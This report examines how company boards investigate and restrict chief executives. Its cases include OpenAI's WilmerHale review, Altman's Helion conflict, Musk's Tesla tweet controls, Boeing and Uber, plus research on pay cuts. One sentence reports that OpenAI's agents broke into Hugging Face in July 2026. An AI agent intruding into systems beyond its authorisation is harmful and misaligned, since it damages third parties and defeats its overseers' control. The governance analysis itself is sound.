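The special committee recommended endorsing the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board expressed full confidence in both, and Altman rejoined it. The company also adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, added board committees and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The stronger conflict policy partly addresses the complaint about the Startup Fund. The other changes could help a future board learn of problems earlier, but none of them restricted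 Altman in particular.

### How legal privilege keeps the findings secret

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. When a law firm investigates for a board, the company can usually withhold the firm's interview notes, analysis and conclusions from courts, regulators and opponents. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that this is why boards favour law firms for such work, and that publishing the findings is generally not in a company's interest. A company that shows a privileged report to outsiders risks losing protection for that report and related material.

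Legal privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, or ordinary business documents merely because a lawyer has read them. MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) reports that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in July 2025 to give Musk documents about Altman's dismissal. An outsider who sues can therefore obtain much of the raw evidence without learning what the investigators concluded from it.

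A board can make the findings even harder to obtain by having the lawyers deliver them orally. Toner and Tasha McCauley objected that OpenAI did not release the report, but there may have been little to release. Mint, relaying the New Yorker, says that no written report came out and the findings were limited to oral briefings. This fits OpenAI's statement that WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times". A person described as close to the inquiry told the New Yorker that it "did not conclude that Sam was a George Washington cherry tree of integrity", a reference to the legend that the young Washington could not tell a lie.

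Oral findings are a poor basis for graduated responses. A director who joins two years later may have to decide whether a new complaint is a first lapse or a repeat. She would have to rely on the memory of the people who heard the findings, and some of them may have left. The three directors elected on the day OpenAI announced the results would be in this position if the committee kept no detailed record of its own.

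Outsiders doubted the review from the start. Gaugush said in December 2023 that it felt "more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and staff. James Park, a law professor at UCLA, thought it would help the new board make credible decisions, but he warned that secrecy would make OpenAI seem to have something to hide. When the summary appeared, Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, noted that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust. The Verge, quoted by Nieman Lab (2024), called the summary "frustratingly light on details".

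The review's timing gives more reason to doubt its independence than anything known about the lawyers. OpenAI had already rehired Altman after nearly all its employees asked for his return. Everyone involved knew that finding he had to go would reopen the crisis. OpenAI says that the committee gave WilmerHale the resources and authority for a comprehensive review, and that the directors were unanimous. This offers some reassurance about the effort, and the firm did criticise how the earlier board had acted, but neither shows that its conclusions about Altman were sound.

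Secrecy also limited how OpenAI could use the review in court. Before the 2026 trial, Musk asked the judge to exclude it, arguing in part that OpenAI had disclosed privileged material selectively. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), issued by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers. It barred defence witnesses from saying that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which the company relied, because testing that claim would have required "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". The judge made no finding that the review was biased.

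A company that relies on its own good faith as a defence can lose the privilege altogether. In a separate copyright case, a court held that OpenAI could not dispute claims of wilful infringement while using privilege to block questions about its state of mind, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). A board that wants to cite a review in its defence should therefore plan from the start to disclose much of it.

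Some organisations publish the findings of their investigations. Legal 500's *Clippers Salary Cap Probe Offers Investigation Tips For Cos* (2026) describes an inquiry for the National Basketball Association into whether the Los Angeles Clippers had evaded the league's limit on players' pay, which the team denied. The law firm Wachtell Lipton interviewed 60 people and reviewed more than 200,000 pages in nearly a year, with no limit on scope or timing. The league published a 36-page summary in which the lawyers set out the evidence for their findings, and named one company that had refused to take part and another whose answers they did not believe. The league was investigating a member team, though, so publishing carried less legal risk than it would for a company investigating its own chief executive. An AI company's board could still ask at the start for two documents: a factual account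 written for release and separate legal advice that stays privileged.

### Internal audit as a standing alternative

An independent review begins only after someone suspects misconduct, and the first interviews may alert the chief executive. A permanent audit team avoids part of this problem because auditors routinely ask for records.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses "internal audit" to mean a specific team rather than any audit done in-house. The team evaluates whether a company's risk management, controls and governance work. It is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, typically to its audit committee. Schuett places it in the Three Lines Model, a common way to divide responsibility for risk. At an AI developer, the engineers who build and test a model would be the first line, and a risk or compliance team that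 supports and challenges them would be the second. The auditors are the third line, so they take no part in building or approving the model. They check whether the other two groups follow the company's rules and report their findings to the directors.

In 2023, an auditor with access to OpenAI's release records could probably have told the board within days whether GPT-4 Turbo's safety review had taken place, without interviewing Altman or any of his critics.

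Schuett argues that internal auditors could identify ineffective risk practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. That evidence is suggestive at best for AI companies, since well-run firms may be more likely to have good auditors.

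He also lists the drawbacks of auditors, which are that they slow work down, may miss a bad practice, and can be captured by senior management. Capture is the most serious drawback when the concern is the chief executive. If the chief executive controls the head of audit's budget, pay and promotion, a formal reporting line to the board does little to make the auditor independent, so the directors should control all three themselves. The board still needs an independent review as well, because an auditor who reviews processes will seldom discover what a chief executive said to one director in private.

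There is little public sign that AI companies have taken up the proposal for an internal audit function. OpenAI did not include one among the main governance changes it announced in March 2024. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses what the auditors should cover, how much technical information they need, whether to employ them or hire them from outside, and how often they should report. It also describes how internal audit could help companies meet their responsibility to assess systemic risks under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. But it treats most of the practical experience as still to come. The auditor in the White House accord of September 2026 is external.

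### Whistleblower lines and SB 53

Most boards first learn of a problem because an employee tells someone. A hotline helps only if complaints can reach the directors without passing through the person they concern. OpenAI's hotline accepts anonymous reports, but the company did not explain in its announcement who reads them or what happens to a complaint about Altman.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risks a way to report concerns anonymously within the company. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. The law also protects these employees from retaliation when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe,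 or a breach of SB 53, to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to investigate.

These protections would not cover an employee who reported that the chief executive had hidden a stake in a supplier, because that causes no catastrophe. The employee would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), says that existing law protects Californian whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone within their company, but not those who go to the press or private third parties. He thinks it probably should not protect disclosures to outside AI safety organisations.

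### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both brought outside safety researchers onto their premises. Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems, with hardware, office space and internal tools. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, Anthropic told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including "model architectures", which it considered at high risk of leaking. OpenAI said researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had assessed its safety systems in a pilot. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

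OpenAI had already given METR and Redwood six days of access after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to Nolan, critics faulted OpenAI for giving METR too little time and access.

These evaluators can test how a model behaves and whether a safeguard works. They have no mandate to establish whether the chief executive told the board the truth, and nobody has given them the executive's messages or the board's minutes for that purpose. Their findings can still help the board indirectly. If a chief executive says that a safeguard is in place and an evaluator finds that it is not, the directors have a discrepancy to pursue. This works only if the evaluators can report to the board without management editing their findings first.

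### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It suspected them of leaking information about the internal design of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, who was then chief scientist at Redwood Research and has since joined METR. Earlier that month, the news site The Information had published a story about a new technique in OpenAI's Astra model that reportedly revealed less of its reasoning. A week before the dismissals, OpenAI's security staff called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal.

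OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that an internal investigation had found breaches of "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that it had not dismissed the people involved "for raising safety concerns or speaking out". A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers dispute this. All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible to humans, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation, which Greenblatt also worked on. Korbak describes disappearing messages as a "basic security best practice".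 Wang says the company told her the reason was repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing, though he works with AI whistleblowers and so is not neutral. Bullock thinks the law would probably not protect the alleged disclosures, since they went to a private organisation. But even if the dismissals were legal, they could still have discouraged people from reporting problems. Korbak says colleagues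 have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. If he is right, the board will hear less from its staff.

Balesni says he had also discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, so at least one director may have known about the argument over model design before the dismissals. In October the three wrote to the board, urging it to work with external safety organisations. The directors could commission an independent review of the dismissals. The investigators could check whether Balesni had the permission he describes, whether OpenAI had tolerated other employees' use of Signal, and who decided to dismiss the three. The published accounts do not show that Altman made that decision.

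## Which powers can be restricted while a leader stays in office?

A board can take away particular powers from a chief executive while leaving the person in office. It can do this during an investigation, which may take months and would otherwise leave the chief executive with full powers until it ends. It can also do this afterward, if the findings are too serious to ignore but not serious enough for dismissal.

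| Restriction | Who can impose it | How to check it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal | The board, or a conflict policy that applies automatically | Minutes, and a log of the leader's contacts about the matter | With the decision, or when the leader gives up the interest |
| Reserved power | The board by resolution, or the bylaws or certificate | Payment and release systems that need proof of approval | Repeal, or an expiry date |
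| Direct board access to staff | The board | Regular meetings without the leader present | Often never |
| Pre-approval of public statements | The board, or a regulator in a settlement | Comparing statements with the approval log | A change of policy, or a court's consent |
| Loss of the chair | The directors, or a regulator in a settlement | Seeing who calls meetings and sets the agenda | The directors elect the leader chair again |
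| Transfer of duties | The board | Asking staff whose instructions they follow | The board reassigns the duties |
| Outside monitor | The board, a regulator or a court | Reports that go straight to whoever appointed the monitor | A fixed term, or a final report certifying compliance |
| Temporary leave | The board, or the leader by agreement | Suspended accounts and a named acting chief executive | A set date, or the board's decision |

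Most of these restrictions fail in a similar way: the leader gives up the formal power but keeps the influence that went with it.

### Recusal and the Helion deal

A weak recusal takes away only a conflicted chief executive's vote on a decision. A strict one also requires the chief executive to leave the room, receive none of the papers and not discuss the matter with anyone who will decide it.

Sam Altman has owned shares in Helion, a nuclear-fusion start-up, since 2014, and he invested another $375 million in 2021. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says his recusal at OpenAI covered "formal decision-making" on Helion. Yet the Journal's report, carried by Mint, says Altman proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in the company. The deal would have valued Helion at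 about $35 billion, more than six times its value in January 2025.

The Journal's sources said the proposal unnerved some employees who heard about it, and staff who considered it doubted Helion's technology. Some avoided a Slack channel set up to discuss the investment because they feared their comments might end up in court. A recusal is supposed to let other people decide freely, which is difficult if they know what their boss wants and are reluctant to write down their objections.

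OpenAI refused the investment, so the people deciding were able to say no. But it signed an agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. Helion has cited that contract in talks with investors, which could raise the value of Altman's stake. Such a contract may be sensible for a company that needs a lot of power, but it means refusing the investment did not remove the conflict.

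Altman left Helion's board in March 2026. In a post quoted by Mint, he said it was hard to serve as a director of both companies once they began discussing a large partnership. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said in a statement that he saw every day why Altman was "so uniquely qualified" to lead the company.

The Journal also reported that Altman asked the Japanese group SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. A recusal limited to OpenAI's own decisions would not cover that request, because the decision was SoftBank's. A better rule would bar a chief executive with a conflict of interest from proposing the deal that creates it, lobbying staff about that deal, or raising it with the company's investors and suppliers. OpenAI has never published its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders cannot tell whether anything Altman reportedly did broke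 it.

A board also has to know about a leader's interest before it can exclude the leader from a related decision. Altman has held stakes in hundreds of start-ups. According to the Journal, he proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his family office had an investment that was not public. People close to OpenAI later said that the talks were no longer active. If the chief executive gave the directors a full list of holdings and updated it with every purchase, the company's lawyers could check each new deal without relying on the chief executive to mention a conflict.

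### Reserved powers and direct access to staff

A reserved power, unlike a recusal, applies even when the chief executive has no personal interest in the decision. A board might require its own approval for contracts above a certain value, the dismissal of the head of safety, or the release of a new model.

The effect of a restriction depends on its wording. If a board requires its approval for contracts above $50 million, a chief executive can sign two for $40 million each with the same supplier without asking, so the rule should count related deals together. A rule about "investments" would have covered OpenAI's proposed stake in Helion but not the electricity agreement. If the rule covers "releases", managers may avoid it by calling the next release a preview.

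A chief executive can also obey the rule and still leave the directors little choice by announcing a launch date and promising the model to customers before seeking approval, which makes refusal very expensive. The board can guard against this by requiring approval before the company makes outside commitments. It should also tell banks and major suppliers about the limit because, under ordinary agency law, a contract can bind the company if the other side reasonably believed that the chief executive had authority to sign it.

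Reserved powers do little good if the directors hear only the chief executive's case for approval. Direct access lets them question the staff who did the work, such as the engineers who tested a model. The law firm Covington & Burling (2017) recommended a version of this to the ride-hailing company Uber, proposing that the compliance team, an ombudsman or the internal auditor report directly to the board's audit committee, so that they could raise serious problems "without having to go through management or the CEO".

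The chief executive can still coach staff before the meeting or ask them afterwards what they said. Directors can make this harder by choosing whom to see at short notice and by holding these meetings routinely, so that an invitation does not mark anyone as an informer. Senior people who resign have less to lose, so directors should speak to them too.

### Approval of public statements: Musk and Tesla

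On 7 August 2018, Elon Musk, then chair and chief executive of Tesla, tweeted that he could take the company private at $420 a share and had secured the funding. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, sued him for fraud. According to the SEC (2018), he had not discussed a price or other specific terms with any potential funder.

*Elon Musk to resign as chair of Tesla board but remain CEO* (Dunlop, 2018) reported that Musk faced a possible ban from serving as an officer or director of any listed company. He nevertheless blocked a first settlement offer, according to *Tesla Had a Generous Offer to End the SEC Probe* (Laursen, 2018). He accepted worse terms after the lawsuit and a 14% fall in Tesla's share price.

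Under the settlement, announced on 29 September 2018, Musk remained chief executive but had to resign as chair and could not return to the role for three years. The court's final judgment of 16 October, recorded by NYU Law, required him to resign within 45 days of the filing of his consent. Tesla had to appoint two independent directors, create a committee of independent directors and put controls on Musk's communications. Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million, and neither admitted or denied the allegations. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Musk later told a court he had agreed "for the immediate survival of Tesla" and added, "I never lied to shareholders."

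The controls on Musk's communications required him to get approval before publishing anything that could contain information important to investors. According to Sherry (2019), the SEC began contempt proceedings over a February 2019 tweet, and the proceedings revealed that Musk had not sought approval for any of his tweets. Musk denied breaking the agreement. In practice, he decided for himself whether a tweet might matter to investors and therefore needed to go to a lawyer for review.

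In April 2019 the two sides replaced this general test with a list of topics that needed a Tesla lawyer's approval. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk, SEC settle legal fight over his tweets about Tesla* (2019), the list included the company's finances, proposed mergers, production and delivery numbers, and forecasts that differed from earlier guidance. Tesla or its independent directors could add topics. A list is much easier to enforce, because people can usually agree on whether a tweet contains a delivery figure even if they disagree about how important the figure is.

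In November 2021 Musk asked his followers whether he should sell 10% of his Tesla shares, and the SEC investigated whether the post complied with the settlement. Musk asked the courts to end the approval requirement, which his lawyer said "chills Mr. Musk's speech". A district judge, Lewis Liman, refused in 2022, saying that Musk simply wished he had not agreed to it (Fortune, 2023). An appeals court upheld that decision in May 2023, noting that the SEC had opened only three inquiries into Musk's tweets since 2018 and that each challenged tweet "plausibly violated" the terms, according to another Fortune report (2023). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2024, as Hawkins reported for The Verge.

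The restriction on Musk's tweets survived because he had accepted it in a court judgment. If Tesla's directors had imposed it themselves, he could have asked them to drop it, and he was a large shareholder with a lot of influence over them. The evidence that the restriction improved his conduct is much weaker. The SEC spotted possible breaches because the tweets were public, but the 2019 dispute ended in a new agreement rather than a finding of contempt. The lawyer who had to approve the tweets also worked for Tesla, which Musk ran.

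The rule was also narrow. Musk disclosed his purchases of Twitter shares late in 2022, and the SEC sued him again in a case unrelated to Tesla. The Spokesman-Review's *Elon Musk settles SEC lawsuit over Twitter disclosures, $1.5 million fine imposed* reports that he called the delay inadvertent, and that a trust in his name agreed in 2026 to pay the $1.5 million fine without admitting wrongdoing.

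An AI company's board could copy the improved version of Tesla's rule. It could list safety test results, release dates and new financing as topics that need approval, and assign the approvals to an outside lawyer chosen by the independent directors.

### Loss of the chair: Boeing

A chief executive who is removed as board chair still runs the company but no longer controls when the board meets or what it discusses. The directors can usually make this change by a simple vote, without changing the person's contract or pay.

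Boeing's board removed Dennis Muilenburg as chair on 11 October 2019 but kept him as chief executive, president and director. Regulators had grounded the company's 737 MAX aircraft that March, after two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing (2019) announced that David Calhoun, the lead independent director, would become chair, and said the change would let Muilenburg concentrate on running the company and returning the aircraft safely to service. Calhoun said the board had "full confidence" in Muilenburg, who said he fully supported the decision.

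Analysts quoted in *Boeing's Board of Directors Strips CEO Muilenburg of His Chairmanship* (Catchpole, 2019) were less sure what it meant and thought it was either a positive step or the beginning of his removal. On 23 December, 73 days after the first announcement, Boeing (2019) said that Muilenburg had resigned as chief executive and director with immediate effect, but also that the board had decided a change of leadership was necessary to restore confidence. Calhoun became chief executive in January, and another director, Lawrence Kellner, took over as chair.

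Removing Muilenburg as chair in October probably made it easier for the board to remove him as chief executive in December. By then the board had a separate chair who could call a meeting about the chief executive without asking him, and who could take over as chief executive. There is little basis for calling the October decision a failed attempt to change Muilenburg's behaviour, because the board did not publicly criticise him at the time or say what he would have to do to keep his job. The aircraft was also still grounded in December, and he could not end the grounding by himself.

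A chair who may become the next chief executive has a personal interest in how the board judges the current one. A board can avoid this problem by choosing someone who has ruled out taking the job. It should also examine the new chair's record. Calhoun had sat on the board responsible for overseeing Muilenburg, and shareholders later sued the directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety. In September 2021 a Delaware judge let the claim against the directors proceed. The directors replied in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that the ruling rested on a partial record and that they remained confident about what the full record would show.

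Musk lost the chair at Tesla but was still chief executive when the three-year ban on his chairing the board ended in 2021. He lost little power because his position rested far more on his shares and his importance to the company than on the chair.

### What research says about separating the two jobs

For years, researchers had consistently found no link between company performance and whether one person was both chief executive and chair. Krause and Semadeni (2013), in *Apprentice, Departure, and Demotion*, suspected that this was because companies separate the jobs in very different ways, and they divided the separations into three types. In an apprentice separation, the chief executive hands that job to a successor but remains chair. In a departure, the person leaves both jobs and two others take over. In a demotion, the chief executive stays but an independent director becomes chair,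 as happened at Boeing.

The sample contained 309 separations at companies in the S&P 1500 and Fortune 1000, two lists of large American companies. Of these, 201 were apprentice separations, 77 were departures, and only 31 were demotions. The researchers compared each company's performance before and after the change, using annual stock returns and securities analysts' recommendations. They treated earlier performance as a continuous scale to test whether a separation helped struggling companies more than successful ones.

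Of the three types of CEO-board chair separation, demotion had by far the largest effect. In a summary for Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, *CEO-Board Chair Separation*, Semadeni (2013) wrote that a demotion reversed a company's annual stock return by 140%. A company whose shares had lost 4% could therefore expect to gain roughly 6% the following year. At successful companies, demotion had the opposite effect. The other two types made almost no difference beyond the usual tendency of very good and very bad years to be followed by more ordinary ones.

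The figures are somewhat uncertain. Semadeni dates the separations to 2003–2005, while Indiana University's announcement, *CEO and chair roles shouldn't be split unless completely necessary, study finds* (2012), dates them to 2002–2006 and puts the reversal at 150%. Because there were only 31 demotions, a few unusual companies could change the result considerably. Applying the 140% figure mechanically would also be unwise, since it would turn a 30% gain into a 42% loss.

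Boards also did not choose at random whom to demote. In a follow-up, *Last dance or second chance?* (2013), the same researchers found that the three types differed in the company's earlier performance, the board's independence and how much longer the chief executive could expect to work. A more independent board might demote the chief executive and also make other changes that help the company. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that demotion can accompany a recovery, but weaker evidence that it causes one.

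The study is weaker still as a guide to misconduct. The researchers measured returns and analysts' opinions, which don't show whether a chief executive started telling the directors the truth. Investors might welcome an independent chair even if the chief executive kept misleading the board. The researchers advise leaving a successful company alone, which makes sense if the aim is to raise the share price. But a board that has caught a successful chief executive lying needs reliable information, and might accept a fall in the share price to get it.

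Boards that take the chair away from a sitting chief executive seldom give it back quickly. Only 10% of the companies that demoted their chief executives in this way recombined the roles of chair and chief executive within a year, compared with 28% after apprentice separations and 17% after departures.

### Transfer of duties and leave: Uber

In June 2017, Uber's board tried to shift power away from its chief executive and co-founder, Travis Kalanick. That February, a former engineer, Susan Fowler, had published allegations of harassment, discrimination and retaliation at Uber. The board hired Covington & Burling to investigate, and former US attorney general Eric Holder led the work.

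Covington's first recommendation was that Uber's board review which of Kalanick's responsibilities other executives should share or take over. A new chief operating officer would be his "full partner" and run daily operations, with "clear lines of demarcation" between the two jobs. Covington also recommended more independent directors and suggested an independent chair. One senior executive would oversee the changes and report directly to the board, with the first report due within three months. The directors unanimously adopted all of these recommendations on 11 June, according to the Associated Press's *Board adopts report on Uber's culture, silent on CEO leave* (2017).

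However, a board can transfer duties only if someone is there to take them on, and Fortune (2017) noted that the chief operating officer's job had been vacant for months. Even with the post filled, staff might have kept taking their questions to Kalanick out of habit or loyalty. A board can reduce this by transferring the budget and the power to hire and fire along with the duties, and by telling staff in writing who now decides what.

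The directors also discussed having Kalanick take time off and perhaps return with less authority, as Fortune (2017) reported earlier. But he and his close allies controlled the shareholder vote. IBTimes UK's *Uber boss Travis Kalanick takes leave of absence* reported that the directors left any decision about leave to him.

He announced his leave on 13 June in a memo published by the Associated Press (2017). He accepted "ultimate responsibility" for the company's situation and said he needed time to become a better leader and to grieve for his mother, who had died the month before. He gave no return date. The executives who reported to him would run the company together, but he would remain available for "the most strategic decisions".

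Kalanick had a sympathetic reason to take time off, but his leave did little to restrict his power. He could still make the most important decisions and judge which decisions those were. Nobody became acting chief executive, so no single person had the authority to overrule him or the job of keeping him out. By contrast, when OpenAI's product chief, Fidji Simo, went on medical leave in April 2026, she named four executives to cover her work. Her leave had nothing to do with misconduct, but disciplinary leave needs at least as much clarity about who covers the leader's work. It also needs suspended access to company accounts, a rule on which staff the leader may contact, and a deadline for the board to decide what happens next.

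On 20 June, a week into the leave, Kalanick received a letter from investors who held about 40% of the votes. Bloomberg's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019) reproduces it in full. The investors demanded that he resign "immediately and permanently" and give two of the three board seats he controlled to independent directors. The letter helped persuade him to step down as chief executive.

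The letter came nine days after the board's vote, so Uber never found out whether a strong chief operating officer could have contained Kalanick. But the investors' demand about board seats shows a gap in the earlier plan. Covington proposed adding independent directors but not taking away the seats Kalanick controlled, and a chief executive who keeps such seats can resist almost any other restriction.

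### Outside monitors

An independent review examines what a leader has already done, while an outside monitor checks whether the leader is complying with a restriction. Regulators and courts sometimes require a monitor as part of a settlement, and a board can also hire one voluntarily. The monitor might read the approval log every month, compare it with payments and releases, and interview a few employees about whether the chief executive is still giving orders in an area someone else is responsible for.

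Neither Tesla nor Uber got an outside monitor. Tesla relied on a committee of its own directors and an in-house lawyer, while Covington suggested that a senior Uber executive oversee the reforms. Insiders know the company better and cost less, but an executive who wants a career there may be reluctant to report the boss.

A monitor depends on access to information, which a chief executive can obstruct by handing over so many documents that the useful ones are hard to find, or by insisting on having a company lawyer in every interview. Whoever appoints the monitor should therefore settle in advance the monitor's right to documents, private interviews and a guaranteed fee. A monitor also tends to become less suspicious after a year of friendly meetings, which is one reason to set a fixed term and appoint someone new if the restriction has to continue.

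### Returning powers in stages

Under staged powers, a leader gains or regains authority only after meeting stated conditions. This gives the leader a reason to comply, which a permanent restriction does not. It also lets the board see how the leader uses a small power before granting a larger one.

Altman's return to OpenAI's board looks like an example. He came back as chief executive in November 2023 without a seat and regained it on 8 March 2024, when OpenAI announced the results of WilmerHale's review. For more than three months he ran the company but had no vote on the inquiry into his dismissal. But OpenAI never said what he had to do to get the seat back, or which findings would have kept him off the board. He kept his authority over staff and products, so the arrangement kept him from voting on the board's decisions but did not test how he would behave with less power.

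Musk's ban from serving as Tesla's chair differed again, because it ended after three years regardless of his conduct. Covington came closer to a staged response when it suggested to Uber that key senior managers could face a probation period, in which they would have to meet minimum performance standards to keep their jobs or pay awards.

Some boards already give chief executives power in stages, though informally. Semadeni found that when a new chief executive and a separate new chair took over, the board was more likely to give the chief executive both jobs if the company did well in the first year. He described that year as "a trial period of sorts". But good results are the wrong condition for giving more power to a leader who has misled the board, because a company can do well under a dishonest chief executive.

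A condition is useful if someone other than the leader can verify it. At Harrow Labs, the invented company whose chief executive hid missing safety tests, the board could start by letting the chief executive approve minor updates again. For six months, an auditor would compare the chief executive's report on each update with the original test records. If the reports matched the records, the chief executive could also approve new models no more capable than the existing ones. The board would keep the decision on more capable models for another year, and it would take back every approval after a single false report.

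Harrow's board would also have to decide whether the restriction ends or continues if the directors don't act. If it lapses after six months unless they renew it, a chief executive with a few allies on the board can end it just by delaying the vote. If it continues until a majority lifts it, the chief executive has a reason to supply the evidence promptly. The second rule is safer after proven dishonesty, while the first is fairer if the board imposed the restriction before it knew the facts.

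Even in a well-designed trial, the chief executive may report minor updates scrupulously because they know the auditor is watching. The temptation to hide a failed test is much stronger when a competitor is about to release a better model and billions of dollars depend on the launch, so the board should keep checking test records after it has returned all the powers.

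## Do pay cuts, clawbacks and reprimands discipline chief executives?

Pay cuts, clawbacks and reprimands give a chief executive a reason to behave better next time, but they leave the person's powers intact. They therefore cannot rule out further misuse of those powers, whereas taking away the power to approve releases prevents the chief executive from misusing it. Researchers know a fair amount about whether pay cuts improve a company's results, but much less about whether any of these penalties makes a dishonest leader more honest.

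### What boards do when misconduct makes the news

For *Scoundrels in the C-Suite*, a 2016 Stanford study, Larcker and Tayan searched news reports from 2000 to 2015 for "CEO" or "chairman" near any of 72 terms, such as "bully", "conceal" and "lying". They kept 38 incidents that drew more than ten separate reports and involved behaviour that was questionable but not clearly illegal. In about a third of these, the chief executive had reportedly lied to the board or shareholders about a personal matter, such as a criminal record or a qualification. The others concerned affairs with subordinates or contractors, questionable use of company money, abusive behaviour and offensive public statements.

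Boards dismissed the chief executive in 58% of the incidents, counting resignations that came with the first reports or after public pressure. In 32% they took other action. Some removed the chief executive as chair or from the board, and some cut or cancelled the bonus. Others only amended the company's code of conduct, which may have had no effect on the chief executive. Boards were known to have started an independent review in 55% of cases.

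These figures probably overstate how often boards dismiss people for such conduct, because cases that boards handle quietly never reach the newspapers. Larcker and Tayan acknowledge that nobody knows how many such cases there are. Press coverage also puts pressure on directors. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business release about a later survey, Larcker said the public was "very willing to fire" chief executives for unethical behaviour, even when it was legal.

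Boards almost always dismissed chief executives for questionable use of company money, but their responses to other misconduct varied. Some dismissed chief executives for false claims on a CV, while others did not. Some companies later took back chief executives they had dismissed. The lender First Marblehead rehired its founder three years after firing him over expensive gifts to a client's employees, and the retailer Restoration Hardware took back a chief executive who was a large shareholder after one year.

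About a fifth of the chief executives had reportedly behaved questionably on some other occasion. That figure is little help in judging lesser sanctions, because it combines earlier with later incidents, and executives who lost their jobs with those who kept them. The study also gives no count of reprimands. Private reprimands do not appear in pay databases or news archives, so researchers have very little data on them.

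### Large pay cuts after poor performance

*CEO pay cuts and forced turnover* (Gao, Harford and Li, 2012) compared large pay cuts with forced departures. It used ExecuComp, a database of executive pay at American companies, to study chief executives with at least three years in office between 1994 and 2005. It counted a cut as large if pay fell by at least 25% from the previous year. It excluded people whose pay had risen by more than 25% the year before, to avoid counting a return to normal after one unusually good year. The study found 927 large cuts and 388 forced departures, according to a summary in strategy+business, *Prodding a CEO with a Deep Pay Cut*.

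The median cut was $1.2 million, and pay fell by 46% on average. Most of the reduction came from smaller awards of shares and options, which fell by a median of 60%, compared with 12% for salary and bonus. A board can therefore make a deep cut by granting less stock the next year, without reducing the salary or recovering past pay.

Poor results, especially a falling share price, made both pay cuts and dismissals more likely. Trouble across the industry did too, which suggests that boards partly punished chief executives for bad luck. When performance was poor, chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs if the company was large or if they owned little of its stock. Pay cuts were more likely where banks, funds and other institutions held most of the shares.

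The companies' shares lost 10% on average in the year of the cut and gained 7% the next year. Average return on assets (profit as a share of everything a company owns) fell by four percentage points to 9% over the three years before the cut, then rose to nearly 12% over the three years after it. The chief executives reduced debt and spent less on new facilities and research. Their pay had become unusually sensitive to performance, so they could earn the money back, and those who turned their companies around regained their full pay within three years.

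Gao and colleagues conclude that the prospect of a large pay cut gives chief executives an incentive to perform, and that cuts often replace dismissal. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the recovery the cuts caused. As with chief executives who lost the chair, some recovery was likely after a terrible year anyway, and directors did not choose at random whom to punish. They may cut the pay of a chief executive they expect to recover and dismiss one they have given up on, in which case the recovery partly reflects the directors' good judgement. The similar improvement after dismissals doesn't settle the question either, because those companies had also been doing badly.

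One way to avoid the problem is to study pay limits that boards did not choose. *Executive Compensation Limits and Executive Turnover* examines a Chinese government policy that restricted executive pay at some companies but not others. More executives left the affected companies, often for employers outside the policy, and those who left had better recent results than those who stayed. But the executives had done nothing wrong, and nobody offered to restore their pay if they improved. The findings are therefore better evidence that low pay drives good managers away than that penalties fail to discipline executives who misbehave.

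The apparent recovery may also be partly an accounting effect. In *Do CEO Paycuts Really Work?*, Lobo, Manchiraju and Sridharan studied 1,496 pay cuts at non-financial companies between 1994 and 2013. They counted only cuts to incentive pay that was not directly tied to performance, to separate deliberate cuts from bonuses that shrank automatically when profits fell. They matched these companies with similar ones that had made no cut.

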